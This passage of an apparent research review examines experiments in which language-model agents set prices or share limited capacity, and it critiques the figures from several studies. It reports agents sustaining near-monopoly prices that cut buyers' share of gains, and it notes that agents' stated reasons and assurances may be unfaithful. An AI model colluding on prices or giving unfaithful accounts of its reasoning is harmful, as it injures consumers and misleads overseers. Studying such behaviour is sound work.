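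Implanting a sentence in an agent's notes also cannot prove that the reasons the agent writes down are its real ones. A model may respond to an implanted sentence about price wars, yet keep prices high for other reasons in the vast majority of rounds, when its notes mention no price war. Bichler and colleagues warn that such explanations can be incomplete or unfaithful and need to be checked against behaviour. A model's assurances are no more reliable. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it replied that it would not.

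### What happens when agents see less

Bichler and colleagues looked for strategy in another way, by taking away the information it needs. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash in two set-ups. In the first, copied from Fish and colleagues, the model receives the full history every round, including the competitor's prices, and sets one price. In the second, the model decides only every 25 or 50 rounds. It receives a summary of its own sales and profits at each price, but not the competitor's prices. It then assigns a probability to each of 21 prices, and a program uses these probabilities to draw prices at random until the next decision. The second set-up is much cheaper to run, which matters for low-value goods.

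Agents with each set-up were tested in a market with fiercer competition, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Each unit costs 0.10, buyers pay up to 0.36, and sellers with equal prices share the customers. Sellers choose from a list of 21 prices, and two sellers are in equilibrium if both charge 0.10, 0.113 or 0.126. Agents with the first set-up still kept prices high, and buyers received 15 per cent of the total gains from trade. When the same model used the second set-up, prices fell close to the equilibrium and buyers received 95 per cent.

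Bichler and colleagues tested which difference mattered by changing one feature of Fish and colleagues' market at a time, with five runs for each version. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the agents chose from a list of prices or gave probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the competitor's price roughly halved the gap between the average price and the Nash price, as did replacing the full history with a summary. Doing both lowered prices further, and with the complete second set-up they fell to 13 per cent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Individual runs varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

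Hiding the competitor's price is similar to the test in which Calvano and colleagues removed the sellers' memory, because an agent cannot easily punish a price cut it does not see. Prices fell when the competitor's price was hidden, so the high prices depend at least partly on seeing it. Hiding it should also make it harder for an agent to tell the effects of its own price from the effects of the competitor's. If that confusion were the main cause of high prices, prices should have risen.

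An agent may also watch the other seller without threatening it, and just copy its price. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired Gemini with a simple program that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a round without sales. From round three, Gemini charged the same price as the program. Since they shared the customers, the program always made a sale and kept raising its price, and both reached the maximum of 0.36 in round 21. Gemini may have realised that matching the program's price would lead the program to raise it, or it may only have been imitating the program.

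The agents' notes cannot settle the question. When agents had full histories and visible prices, 96 to 99 per cent of their notes discussed the competitor, compared with 3 to 6 per cent when they saw only a summary of their own results. Agents sometimes wrote that they would not undercut the competitor because it would respond by lowering its future prices. But changing the information changed both the notes and the prices, so the two may be linked only because both depend on the information.

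One run even suggests that high prices did not depend on punishment. An agent with the first set-up competed against one that received summaries and gave probabilities, but made a decision every round and could see its competitor's price. In the last 100 rounds, the first agent always charged 0.36. The second charged the same in two thirds of those rounds and won every customer in the others by charging one step less. It earned 66 per cent of the two sellers' combined profits, and the first agent never retaliated. When the second agent could not see its competitor's price, the first repeatedly cut its price to win back customers and then raised it again. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest": one seller maintains a high price, and sellers profit by undercutting it. They do not claim that it is an equilibrium, because they did not test whether a seller could have earned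 more with a different strategy.

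## More than two sellers, and sellers running different models

When one of two sellers cuts its price, the other knows who did it, and a price cut in return hurts only the seller that started. With three or more sellers, it may be unclear who cut first, and a price cut in return hurts every competitor, including those that kept their prices high. Undercutting is also more tempting, because a seller that does it alone takes customers from several competitors at once.

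### Why high prices are harder to keep with more sellers

The grim-trigger condition, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), measures how much patience high prices require. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, the best undercutting price p satisfies p − 1 = μ/(1 − q), where q is the share of buyers that the undercutting seller attracts while the others stay at the monopoly price. Solving this for two and for four sellers gives:

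| | Two sellers | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly price | 1.925 | 2.054 |
| Best undercutting price | 1.66 | 1.61 |
| Profit from undercutting alone (T) | 0.4117 | 0.3551 |
| Profit at the monopoly price (R) | 0.3375 | 0.2011 |
| Profit at the Nash price (P) | 0.2229 | 0.0815 |
| Threshold for δ | 0.39 | 0.56 |

Undercutting raises a seller's profit for one round by 22 per cent in the two-seller market and by 77 per cent in the four-seller market. The threshold is higher with four sellers because the absolute gain from undercutting doubles, while the loss in each later round barely changes, from 0.115 to 0.120. The threshold is 0.49 for three sellers and 0.62 for five. If the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer, the threshold is about 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.75 for four.

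The condition assumes that every other seller joins the punishment. Suppose sellers A, B, C and D all charge 2.05 and B cuts its price to 1.61. B's profit rises from 0.201 to 0.355, and each of the others' profits falls to 0.103. If only A matches the new price, B still earns 0.238, which is more than before its cut. C and D, which have kept their prices at 2.05, drop to 0.069 each, and to them A looks like a second undercutter. B earns less than it did before the cut only if at least two of the other three sellers match its price.

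Each seller must also rely on more competitors to keep their prices high. If a seller estimates that each of three competitors is 80 per cent likely to do so, and they decide independently, it can be only 51 per cent sure that all three will.

If every seller can see every price, it is easy to identify who cut prices. If A sees only its own sales, it cannot tell whether B alone has cut its price to 1.61 or all three competitors have cut theirs to 1.81, because either change would roughly halve A's sales.

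### Punishing without knowing who cut

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) showed how sellers can keep prices up even when they can't identify a cheat. The firms in its model choose how much to produce, and each sees only its own output and the market price, a situation economists call imperfect monitoring. The price depends on total output and on random changes in demand, so a low price may mean that a firm overproduced or that buyers wanted less.

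The firms use a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they start a price war, in which all of them produce the competitive quantity for a fixed number of rounds before returning to the smaller, collusive one. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms could work this out, but they still have to carry out the price war, because otherwise overproducing would be profitable. A temporary fall in prices can therefore be part of successful collusion.

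Keppo and colleagues use a simpler version to predict what happens when two sellers have unequal data. A price cut by one seller is detected by the other with probability ρ, which stands for how well that other seller can see its competitor's prices. Detection leads to a permanent return to the Nash price, and there are no false alarms. The threshold becomes

δ ≥ (T − R)/[(T − R) + ρ(R − P)].

At ρ = 1, this is the ordinary grim-trigger condition. With the two-seller payoffs in the table above, halving ρ raises the threshold from 0.39 to 0.56, about as much as going from two sellers to four. The seller with the better data has more reason to undercut, because its competitor is less likely to notice.

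Their model also covers sellers with unequal patience. Both sellers must meet the threshold, so a patient seller cannot make up for an impatient one. The model allows sellers only the collusive price and the Nash price, which rules out the most profitable undercut. In the market above, this restriction would lower the two-seller threshold from 0.39 to about 0.21, so the model is better for predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

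### Sellers with different patience or data

To test these predictions, Keppo and colleagues gave the pricing task to an open reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The prompt told each agent its discount factor, which was 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for a short-sighted one. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5 per cent of one another for 100 consecutive rounds. The table gives the results for two sellers:

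| Pair | Average price | Rise over Nash price | Rounds until the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Patient and short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Full data and own data only | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Two short-sighted sellers | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| Larger and smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Language model and fixed Q-learning | 1.51 | 2% | 1,000 |
| Language model and adapting Q-learning | 1.58 | 8% | 1,000 |

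Unequal patience and unequal data both lowered prices, as the model predicts. But the model also implies that a seller with a discount factor of 0 will not keep to any price above the Nash price, and the pair that included such a seller settled 10 per cent above it. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted one about 1.60. The most profitable reply to 1.65 in a single round is about 1.55, so the short-sighted seller's price was too high for its stated goal. This mistake cost it only about 1 per cent of its profit, a loss that would be easy to miss.

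In the experiment with unequal data, one agent saw its competitor's past prices and the other saw only its own prices, sales and profits. The better-informed agent ended up charging 1.55 and its competitor 1.60, which fits the prediction about which agent has more reason to undercut. The other agent kept its price at 1.60 even though it could have noticed the undercutting from its own sales. Demand in this market isn't random, and a cut from 1.60 to 1.55 takes about 9 per cent of the competitor's sales.

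Keppo and colleagues repeated these comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition, and report the same pattern. Two patient sellers raised prices by 57 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the pair with unequal patience and 42 per cent for the pair with unequal data. But the monopoly price is only 31 per cent above the Nash price. If both sellers charged the average price in each case, the collusion index would be about 0.14 for the two patient sellers, 0.96 with unequal patience and 0.83 with unequal data. Because the identical sellers had overshot the monopoly price, the differences between sellers lowered prices but probably raised profits, which is hard to call a breakdown of collusion.

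### Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program or a smaller model

The Q-learning sellers in these experiments had first trained against another Q-learning program. Some then kept their strategy fixed, while others continued learning. No run with either kind met the condition for ending early. In the examples Keppo and colleagues describe, the language model held its price steady, with the stated aim of encouraging cooperation, but eventually lowered it as the Q-learning program kept jumping between prices. Keppo and colleagues conclude that mixing types of algorithm disrupts collusion entirely.

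The prices support a weaker conclusion. For runs that did not end early, the average uses only the lowest price in round 1,000, so it understates what the sellers charged. Even so, the pair with an adapting Q-learning program ended 8 per cent above the Nash price, slightly more than the pair with unequal data, whose collusion Keppo and colleagues class as medium. A thousand rounds is also very short for Q-learning, so the adapting program may not have had time to learn how the language model behaves.

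Some field evidence supports the general idea. Assad and colleagues found that in German petrol markets with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. However, the study compares stations with and without software, so it doesn't show what happens when two stations use different programs.

A difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price. Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, and prices ended 21 per cent above the Nash level, though they took more than twice as long to get there. They describe the larger model as the leader because it kept its price steadier and the smaller one gradually moved towards it. But the smaller model charged more on average, both early in their example run and at the end, when it charged about 1.80 and the larger model about 1.75.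 At those prices, the larger model earns about 15 per cent more, so it is at least as reasonable to say that the smaller model kept prices up and the larger one profited.

### From two sellers to five

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient sellers, all using the 32-billion-parameter model. They report price rises of 36, 11 and 3 per cent. These percentages all use the Nash price for two sellers, 1.47, as the baseline, but the Nash price falls as sellers join. The last two columns below are calculated with the correct benchmarks for each market, assuming that every seller charges the average price:

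| Sellers | Nash price | Monopoly price | Average price | Reported rise | Rise over own Nash price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.36 |

Collusion still weakens from three sellers to five, but far less than reported. Four sellers raised prices by about the same percentage as two. The five-seller market never met the condition for ending early, so its figure is again the lowest price in the last round and probably too low. That condition is also harder to meet with five sellers, because all ten pairs of prices must be within 5 per cent of each other, instead of the one pair in a two-seller market.

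Three sellers did best, charging exactly the monopoly price of $2.00. They may have found it by trial and error, but $2.00 is also a round number and so an obvious focal point, and one agent explained its choice by saying that $2.00 matched its competitors' prices. Changing the cost or the product quality so that the monopoly price became, for example, $2.13 would show which explanation is right.

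The lower prices with four and five sellers are more likely due to greater uncertainty about what the other sellers would do than to impatience. The sellers' written reasons support this, moving from confident matching with three sellers to worries about being undercut with five. Impatience cannot explain the lower prices because the agents' stated discount factor was 0.95, well above the five-seller threshold of 0.62, so the monopoly price was still an equilibrium. *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reports that people also find collusion harder in larger groups, based on quantity-setting experiments.

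In the winner-takes-all market of Bichler and colleagues, where prices cannot exceed 0.36, larger groups of Gemini 3 Flash agents did not always charge less. Three sellers with full price histories kept driving the price down and raising it again, and the lowest price on offer averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds. Four such sellers started similarly, but all charged 0.36 from round 74 until the end. Prices fell almost to the equilibrium level in three-seller markets that mixed these agents with agents that received summaries and gave probabilities. Each market had only one run, so the difference between three and four sellers could easily be due to chance.

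### Four models in one market

Lee kept the number of sellers at four and varied which companies' models they used. The models were the cheapest versions available from four developers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee set each model's reasoning to the lowest level its developer allows. All sellers received the same shortened version of P1, the prompt that led to the higher prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments. Each round, every seller saw all four prices from the last 20 rounds, its own sales and profits, and two short notes it had written in the previous round.

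Eleven market compositions were possible with four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one of each. Lee ran every composition 20 times for 200 rounds. The table covers the last 50 rounds. A run counts as settled if any seller changed its price in at most five of those rounds:

| Market | Mean collusion index | Average price | Settled runs | Consumer-surplus index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
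| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 | −0.01 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 | 0.32 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 | 0.69 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 | 0.85 |
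| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 | 0.91 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 | 0.94 |

In markets where all sellers ran the same model, Claude and Gemini sellers kept most of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, and DeepSeek sellers kept about a quarter. Half of the DeepSeek runs ended near the Nash price after a series of one-cent cuts. GPT sellers earned less than they would have by competing, yet buyers in their markets were slightly worse off than under a monopoly.

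### Gemini's first price and GPT's drift

Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 in every run, and every Claude seller at 2.50. Four Gemini sellers therefore started at the same price, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. In most runs they lowered their prices to a much more profitable level. In four runs, according to Lee, they stayed at 3.00, where each earned 0.034 per round, less than half of the Nash profit. Their notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had any reason to leave.

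The sellers had failed to coordinate on a price that was better for all of them. They had settled on the first price they all posted, and each wrongly expected to lose by changing its price alone. A single seller that cut its price to 1.79 would have earned about 0.54, sixteen times as much, for as long as the others kept their prices unchanged. Even a return to the Nash price would have more than doubled its profit, so the threat of one couldn't have deterred it. The sellers believed they faced a coordination problem, but given the actual payoffs, each was making an ordinary mistake. This differs from the case of the mismatched lens mounts, where a firm really does lose by changing alone.

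Fewer than four runs may have frozen at 3.00. The collusion index at that price is −0.40, so with four such runs, the mean could reach 0.72 only if the other sixteen earned exactly the monopoly profit. The median of 0.87 rules that out. Lee also says that 18 of the 20 runs earned substantially more than the Nash profit. The figures would fit better if two runs had frozen at 3.00 and two others at a less extreme price still well above the monopoly level.

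Markets with four GPT sellers failed in another way, with prices drifting up to between 2.8 and 3.2 in 14 of the 20 runs and falling below cost in two. The agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers and adjust if the gap became too large. If all four sellers follow such a rule, nothing ties the price to costs or demand, and it follows whichever seller moved last. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, the two patient GPT-5-mini sellers also ended up well above the monopoly price, so the problem may not be limited to the smallest model.

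Lee concludes that instability is contagious, since only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without it. Part of this difference follows from the definition of a settled run. A run does not count as settled if more than 10 per cent of rounds contain a price change by any seller, and GPT sellers changed their prices in 23 per cent of rounds after round 30. A GPT seller can therefore keep a run from counting as settled even if its competitors never change their prices. Lee says that the other models did react to GPT's price changes. Counting only the other models' price changes, or replacing the GPT sellers in the middle of a run, would show how much GPT unsettles them.

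### Who leads and who collects

Mixing models did not reduce collusion in general. The mean index was 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across the single-model markets, a difference that could be chance. Which models were present mattered more. Two DeepSeek sellers next to two Gemini sellers had an average index of 0.87, compared with 0.24 for DeepSeek sellers among themselves. Claude seemed to have the opposite effect when Gemini was absent, as both such pairings had a lower index than the average of the two models' single-model markets. None of Lee's seven comparisons of this kind stays significant in the main test after correction for their number, though the pattern across them is more convincing than any single comparison.

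In Lee's explanation, the market price usually starts high and falls during the first 30 rounds, while all the models are adjusting their prices. Gemini and Claude then almost stop adjusting, so the price stays near the level it has reached. Gemini opens with the highest price, and markets that include it tend to settle at a higher price.

The models that charged slightly less than Gemini earned more. In the markets with DeepSeek, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. The demand formula implies that this 6-cent difference gives each DeepSeek seller about 18 per cent more profit than each Gemini seller. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. The order is not quite as consistent as Lee says, because Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek when the market had one seller of each model. The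 difference in profit between Claude and Gemini is also small, and they earned the same in 14 of their 20 runs.

Economists have described this division of profits among human sellers as price leadership. *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) analyses a market in which a group of firms sets a high price and the remaining firms take that price as given. The leaders have to restrict their sales to keep the price up, while the followers sell as much as they like at that price. Followers earn more per firm as a result, so each firm would prefer that others lead.

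In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) found something similar with five GPT-4 sellers that chose quantities instead of prices. The sellers began with market shares of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 per cent. In all three runs, the four larger sellers produced less than their Nash quantities, and prices ended 12 to 32 per cent above the Nash level. The smallest seller did not help raise the price, since it produced more than its Nash quantity, but it earned over twice its Nash profit, the largest gain relative to size.

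Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the larger sellers held back on purpose, citing the same agents' nearly optimal investment decisions. But the best investment was almost always the maximum allowed, which is much easier to find than the best quantity. Their two-seller tests are better evidence, because GPT-4 held back only when it faced another copy of itself. It found the Nash quantity in all three runs against a program that always played that quantity, and in all three against a program that chose its best reply to the previous round.

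Gemini's behaviour doesn't support the foresight that "leader" suggests. It opened at 3.00 whoever the other sellers were, and its price ended up highest because it started highest and stopped adjusting. After round 30, when a competitor newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their price only 22 per cent of the time and Claude sellers only 18 per cent. Because undercutting so rarely provoked retaliation, the high prices are hard to call collusion in the narrow sense used by Calvano and colleagues. Lee counts any gap of a cent or more as an undercut, so many undercuts may have been too small to be worth answering. Still, a seller in a settled Claude or Gemini market would probably have gained from a larger cut, and few seem to have tried one.

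The roles can also change with the model. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that received the full price history with one that received a summary, and both could see each other's prices. When both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, the agent with the summary undercut the other and took 86 per cent of the profit. When both ran on GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning switched on, the agent with the full history took 96 per cent. With reasoning switched off, the two GPT agents charged the maximum price in almost every round and shared the profit equally. These are single runs, but they suggest that "leader" and "follower" should not be treated as fixed traits of an agent's design.

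### How fragile collusion is with four sellers

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile and becomes difficult with four sellers. In Lee's experiment, however, four Claude sellers usually settled on a single high price within 10 to 15 rounds, and 17 of their 20 runs ended close to the monopoly profit. Both studies used the same demand formula and the same cost and quality parameters.

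The baseline explains part of the disagreement. Measured against the four-seller benchmarks, Keppo and colleagues' agents have a collusion index of about 0.57, which is partly collusive in Lee's categories and just below near-monopoly. The choice of model probably explains much of the rest. Keppo and colleagues used a DeepSeek model for all their main experiments. DeepSeek was also much less collusive than Claude and Gemini in Lee's experiments, so Keppo and colleagues might have called collusion robust if they had used Claude.

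Other differences are harder to assess. Lee's agents answered with little or no reasoning, while Keppo and colleagues used a reasoning model. Lee's prompt mentions long-run profit, while Keppo and colleagues' prompt includes a discount factor. Keppo and colleagues also treat closely matched prices as a sign of sustained collusion, but their short-sighted sellers met the same condition at the Nash price, and four Gemini sellers stuck at 3.00 would have met it too.

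Keppo and colleagues changed the sellers' goals, data, type of algorithm and size, mostly in pairs, while Lee changed only the developer. Markets whose sellers differ in all these respects, as real sellers presumably do, remain untested. Lee also ran no two-seller markets, so Lee's results cannot show whether Claude would have colluded more with a single competitor.

Bichler and colleagues showed one seller profiting from another's high price in a two-seller experiment. An experiment needs at least three sellers to show how a price war between two affects a third, or whether a group will punish a seller that none of its members could deter alone. With only two sellers, each agent also has just one competitor to follow. In a larger market, an agent that follows the cheapest competitor will pull the price down, while one that follows the majority may keep it unchanged.

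Results for two models at a time also do not predict what a more varied market will do. The six markets with two models had an average collusion index of 0.36. When Lee put one seller of each model into the same market, the index was 0.02, and half of the runs ended near the Nash price.

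## Sharing a limited capacity

A charging station, a wireless channel or a small market works well only if some of the agents sharing it hold back, and the rules don't determine which ones. These agents need to make different choices, whereas sellers who want high prices do best when they all make the same choice.

### The bar, the minority and the market

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the best-known example in 1994. El Farol is a bar in Santa Fe that was pleasant on music nights unless it was crowded. In Arthur's example, 100 people decide separately whether to go, knowing only how many went in past weeks, and the bar feels crowded when more than 60 turn up. In *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026) assign each person a gain for going on an uncrowded night, a loss for going on a crowded one, and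 zero for staying at home.

A forecast proves wrong if everyone acts on it. If all 100 people expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is crowded, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes. In Arthur's simulations, each person had several rules of thumb for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week", and used whichever had recently been most accurate. Because people used different rules, attendance hovered around the limit, though with large swings.

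Challet and Zhang introduced the minority game in 1997 as a simple model of sharing a limited capacity. In each round, an odd number of agents choose between two options, and those who chose the less popular one win. Each agent has a few fixed strategies and uses the one that would have scored best so far. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible sequence of the last M results, so it has eight entries when M = 3.

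Miscoordination does less harm in the market-entry games from the first section, because each extra entrant lowers the payoff a little instead of turning success into failure. *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games* (2026) uses a version where a firm that stays out gets a fixed payment v, and a firm that enters gets v + h(c − m), where c is the capacity, m is the number of entrants and h is a positive number. Any outcome with c or c − 1 entrants is an equilibrium. In the equilibrium where all n firms enter at random with the same probability, the average number of entrants is n(c − 1)/(n − 1). For 20 firms and a capacity of 12, that is 11.6, so self-interest alone brings average entry close to capacity.

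### What people and simple programs do

People seem to manage the market-entry game well as a group. *The Coordination Gap* cites 1998 experiments by Rapoport and colleagues in which total entry settled near the efficient level, although individual choices remained hard to predict. Mori and Johnson report that in other congestion games, Chmura and Pitz found that human totals swing back and forth, often reach extremes and rarely settle at a Nash equilibrium. The gradual payoffs of the market-entry game may explain part of the difference.

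Q-learning programs can learn to share a bar with limited capacity if they have enough information and experiment the right amount. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which each program was given the previous round's attendance. The programs coordinated as well as possible when they experimented moderately and gave weight to both past experience and future rewards. Most of them settled into stable habits, while one kept switching, which helped everyone except itself. With too little experimentation, the programs got stuck in a partly coordinated pattern. With too much, they used the bar less efficiently than if they had decided by coin flip. In earlier experiments, programs that were given only their own past actions produced large and lasting swings in attendance.

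Sharing is even harder when there are many places to choose from. In the Kolkata restaurant problem, there are as many restaurants as customers, and a customer eats only if nobody else picks the same restaurant. Customers who choose at random eat about 37 per cent of the time. Polenakis and colleagues report that learning raises this to between 50 and 80 per cent.

### Why similar reasoners fail

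Mori and Johnson argue that language models overload a shared resource because they reason alike. Agents that read the same history in the same way will often decide to request the resource in the same round. To see what this does to total demand, suppose that each of N agents makes a request with probability p. Total demand A averages Np, and its variance is

Var(A) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. It is 0 if they choose independently and 1 if they always choose alike.

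If 100 people each go to the bar with probability 0.6 and choose independently, attendance has a standard deviation of 4.9. A correlation of only 0.1 between any two people's choices raises it to 16.2, so nights with 45 or 75 visitors become common. Sharing the capacity well requires a negative correlation. With N agents and a correlation of −1/(N − 1), demand is the same in every round. Two agents achieve this by taking turns.

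The effect on how often demand exceeds capacity is less simple. Take four agents and two places, and suppose that with probability ρ all four copy a single random choice, and otherwise they choose independently. The table gives the percentage of rounds with overload:

| Chance that each agent requests | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31 | 37 | 50 |
| 65% | 56 | 59 | 65 |
| 80% | 82 | 81 | 80 |
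| 90% | 95 | 93 | 90 |

In the first row, average demand equals capacity, and copying makes overload much more common. In the last two rows, average demand is far above capacity, and copying makes overload slightly less common because the agents sometimes all hold back at once. A high overload rate is therefore poor evidence of correlated reasoning unless one also knows how often the agents make requests.

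Game theory supports the general concern about similarity. *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) proves that, in a class of congestion games, more similar information leaves fewer equilibria in which all players follow the same non-random rule. Intuitively, if all players see the same signal, a rule such as "enter when the signal is good" makes them all enter at once.

### Three or four agents and one or two places

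Mori and Johnson tested language models in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and one or two places. Each agent knew how many agents and places there were, saw recent attendance, and was told to maximise its total payoff. It did not know the others were also language models. Most personality prompts gave the agent a disposition, such as caution or optimism.

An agent gets +1 if it requests a place when demand is within capacity or holds back when there is an overload, and −1 otherwise. Holding back when there is room therefore carries the same penalty as requesting a place during an overload.

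As a benchmark, Mori and Johnson use agents that each request a place at random with probability C/N, where C is the number of places and N the number of agents, so that average demand equals capacity. With three agents and one place, nobody requests in 8 rounds out of 27 and exactly one agent does in 12. The other 7 rounds are overloaded, which gives the rate of 25.9 per cent mentioned earlier. With four agents and two places, each agent requests with probability 1/2, and three or four of them do so in 5 rounds out of 16, or 31.25 per cent.

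The language models did much worse. With four agents and two places, the smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the resource in 53.8 per cent of rounds, and the larger ones (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5 per cent. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable models can make a group less safe.

They also admit that the comparison is confounded. The number of agents, the capacity, the model size, the personality prompts and the source of randomness all varied at once across the 43 runs, so the larger models may simply have had more prompts that encourage requests. They report no margins of error or significance tests.

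The figures are also hard to reconcile. With two places, an overload requires at least three of the four agents. Overloads occurred in 72.5 per cent of rounds, so the average agent must have joined one in at least 54 per cent of rounds. But when Mori and Johnson sorted their agents by behaviour, 19 of the 20 from the four-agent experiments with large models fell into a group whose average was 21 per cent.

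### How much overload self-interest predicts

The benchmark assumes that agents try to match demand to capacity, but the models were told to earn points. The symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which every agent requests with the same probability, gives a fairer prediction.

With three agents and one place, requesting wins if both others hold back, which has probability (1 − p)². Holding back wins if both others request, which has probability p². The two are equal at p = 1/2, and the resource is then overloaded in 50 per cent of rounds. With four agents and two places, requesting wins if at most one of the other three requests, and holding back wins only if all three do:

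(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³.

The solution is p ≈ 0.653. Three or four agents then request with probability 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, or 56.8 per cent.

The last row of the next table shows what happens if holding back always pays 0, as in the version of El Farol that Polenakis and colleagues describe, and the other payoffs stay at +1 and −1:

| Overload rate (%) | Three agents, one place | Four agents, two places |
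|---|---|---|
| Random requests that match capacity | 25.9 | 31.25 |
| Equilibrium with Mori and Johnson's payoffs | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| Equilibrium if holding back pays 0 | 20.7 | 31.25 |

The penalty for holding back when there is room thus accounts for the whole difference between the benchmark and the equilibrium in the four-agent game. It makes matching capacity unstable. Against three agents that toss coins, requesting wins half the time and holding back wins one time in eight, so an agent that follows its instructions should request every time. Mori and Johnson show in an appendix that the probability with the most expected winners in the three-agent game also leads to 50 per cent overload, but they prefer the lower benchmark because they are concerned with safety.

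The smaller models overloaded the resource slightly less than self-interested players would in equilibrium. The larger models were 41 points above the benchmark, and the equilibrium explains about 26 of those points. Correlated reasoning can explain at most the rest, which also has other possible explanations. For example, four agents that choose independently overload the resource 72.5 per cent of the time if each requests it 74 per cent of the time instead of 65. The game also has equilibria in which the same three agents request the resource in every round and always overload it. None of the three can gain by withdrawing alone, because demand would then fall to two and the agent that held back would lose.

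Three-agent runs in which large models all had the same personality prompt give more direct evidence on correlation. Cautious agents overloaded the single place in 25 per cent of rounds, contrarians in 70, trend-followers in 81 and optimists in 89. Mori and Johnson also report a diversity score based on squared correlations between agents. The scores imply typical correlations of about 0.06 to 0.14 in size, compared with 0.19 for agents that tossed coins. The score does not distinguish positive from negative correlations and counts an agent that never changes its choice as uncorrelated, so it could miss some herding.

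Still, the optimists' request rates alone are enough to explain their overloads. Mori and Johnson put these rates near 90 per cent, and three agents making independent requests at that rate would overload a single place in 97 per cent of rounds. The optimists shared a bias towards requesting the resource nearly all the time, rather than a reaction to the latest attendance figures. Adding a little randomness to each decision would not remove this bias, but a different prompt might.

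### Larger groups and newer models

Johnson ran a similar game with seven agents, one to six places and the same payoffs. The models were tiny by current standards, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each one predicted the next number in a list of attendance figures, without reasoning about the game, and a program turned the prediction into the chance that an agent would request a place. Some agents tended to follow the prediction and others to do the opposite.

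When places were scarce, independent random requests caused the fewest overloads. When places were plentiful, diverse agents that learned from their results did better. The advantage switched when there were places for about half of the agents. With only one place, diverse learning agents that also formed groups overloaded it in 91.5 per cent of rounds, while random requests averaging one per round would overload it in about 26 per cent.

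The crossover near one half is due in large part to the design. Johnson spread the agents' tendency to follow the prediction evenly from 0 to 1. If all seven agents receive the same prediction, their average chance of requesting a place is one half whatever the prediction, so three or four request one in a typical round. If every agent requests with a chance of one half, demand exceeds one place in 94 per cent of rounds, two places in 77 per cent and three in 50 per cent, but five places in only 6 per cent. The result is a warning about agents that don't adjust their demand to capacity, but the ratio of one half may not apply to other systems.

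Showing agents more of what the others did can make sharing worse. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, play El Farol for 20 rounds with a limit of seven. By default, each agent saw its own history and a summary of the last round. Ilami and Heydari then added links, each of which let one agent see another's past choices. They varied the number of links from zero to all 90 possible, with 12 runs at each level. The group's total payoff tended to fall as the number of links rose.

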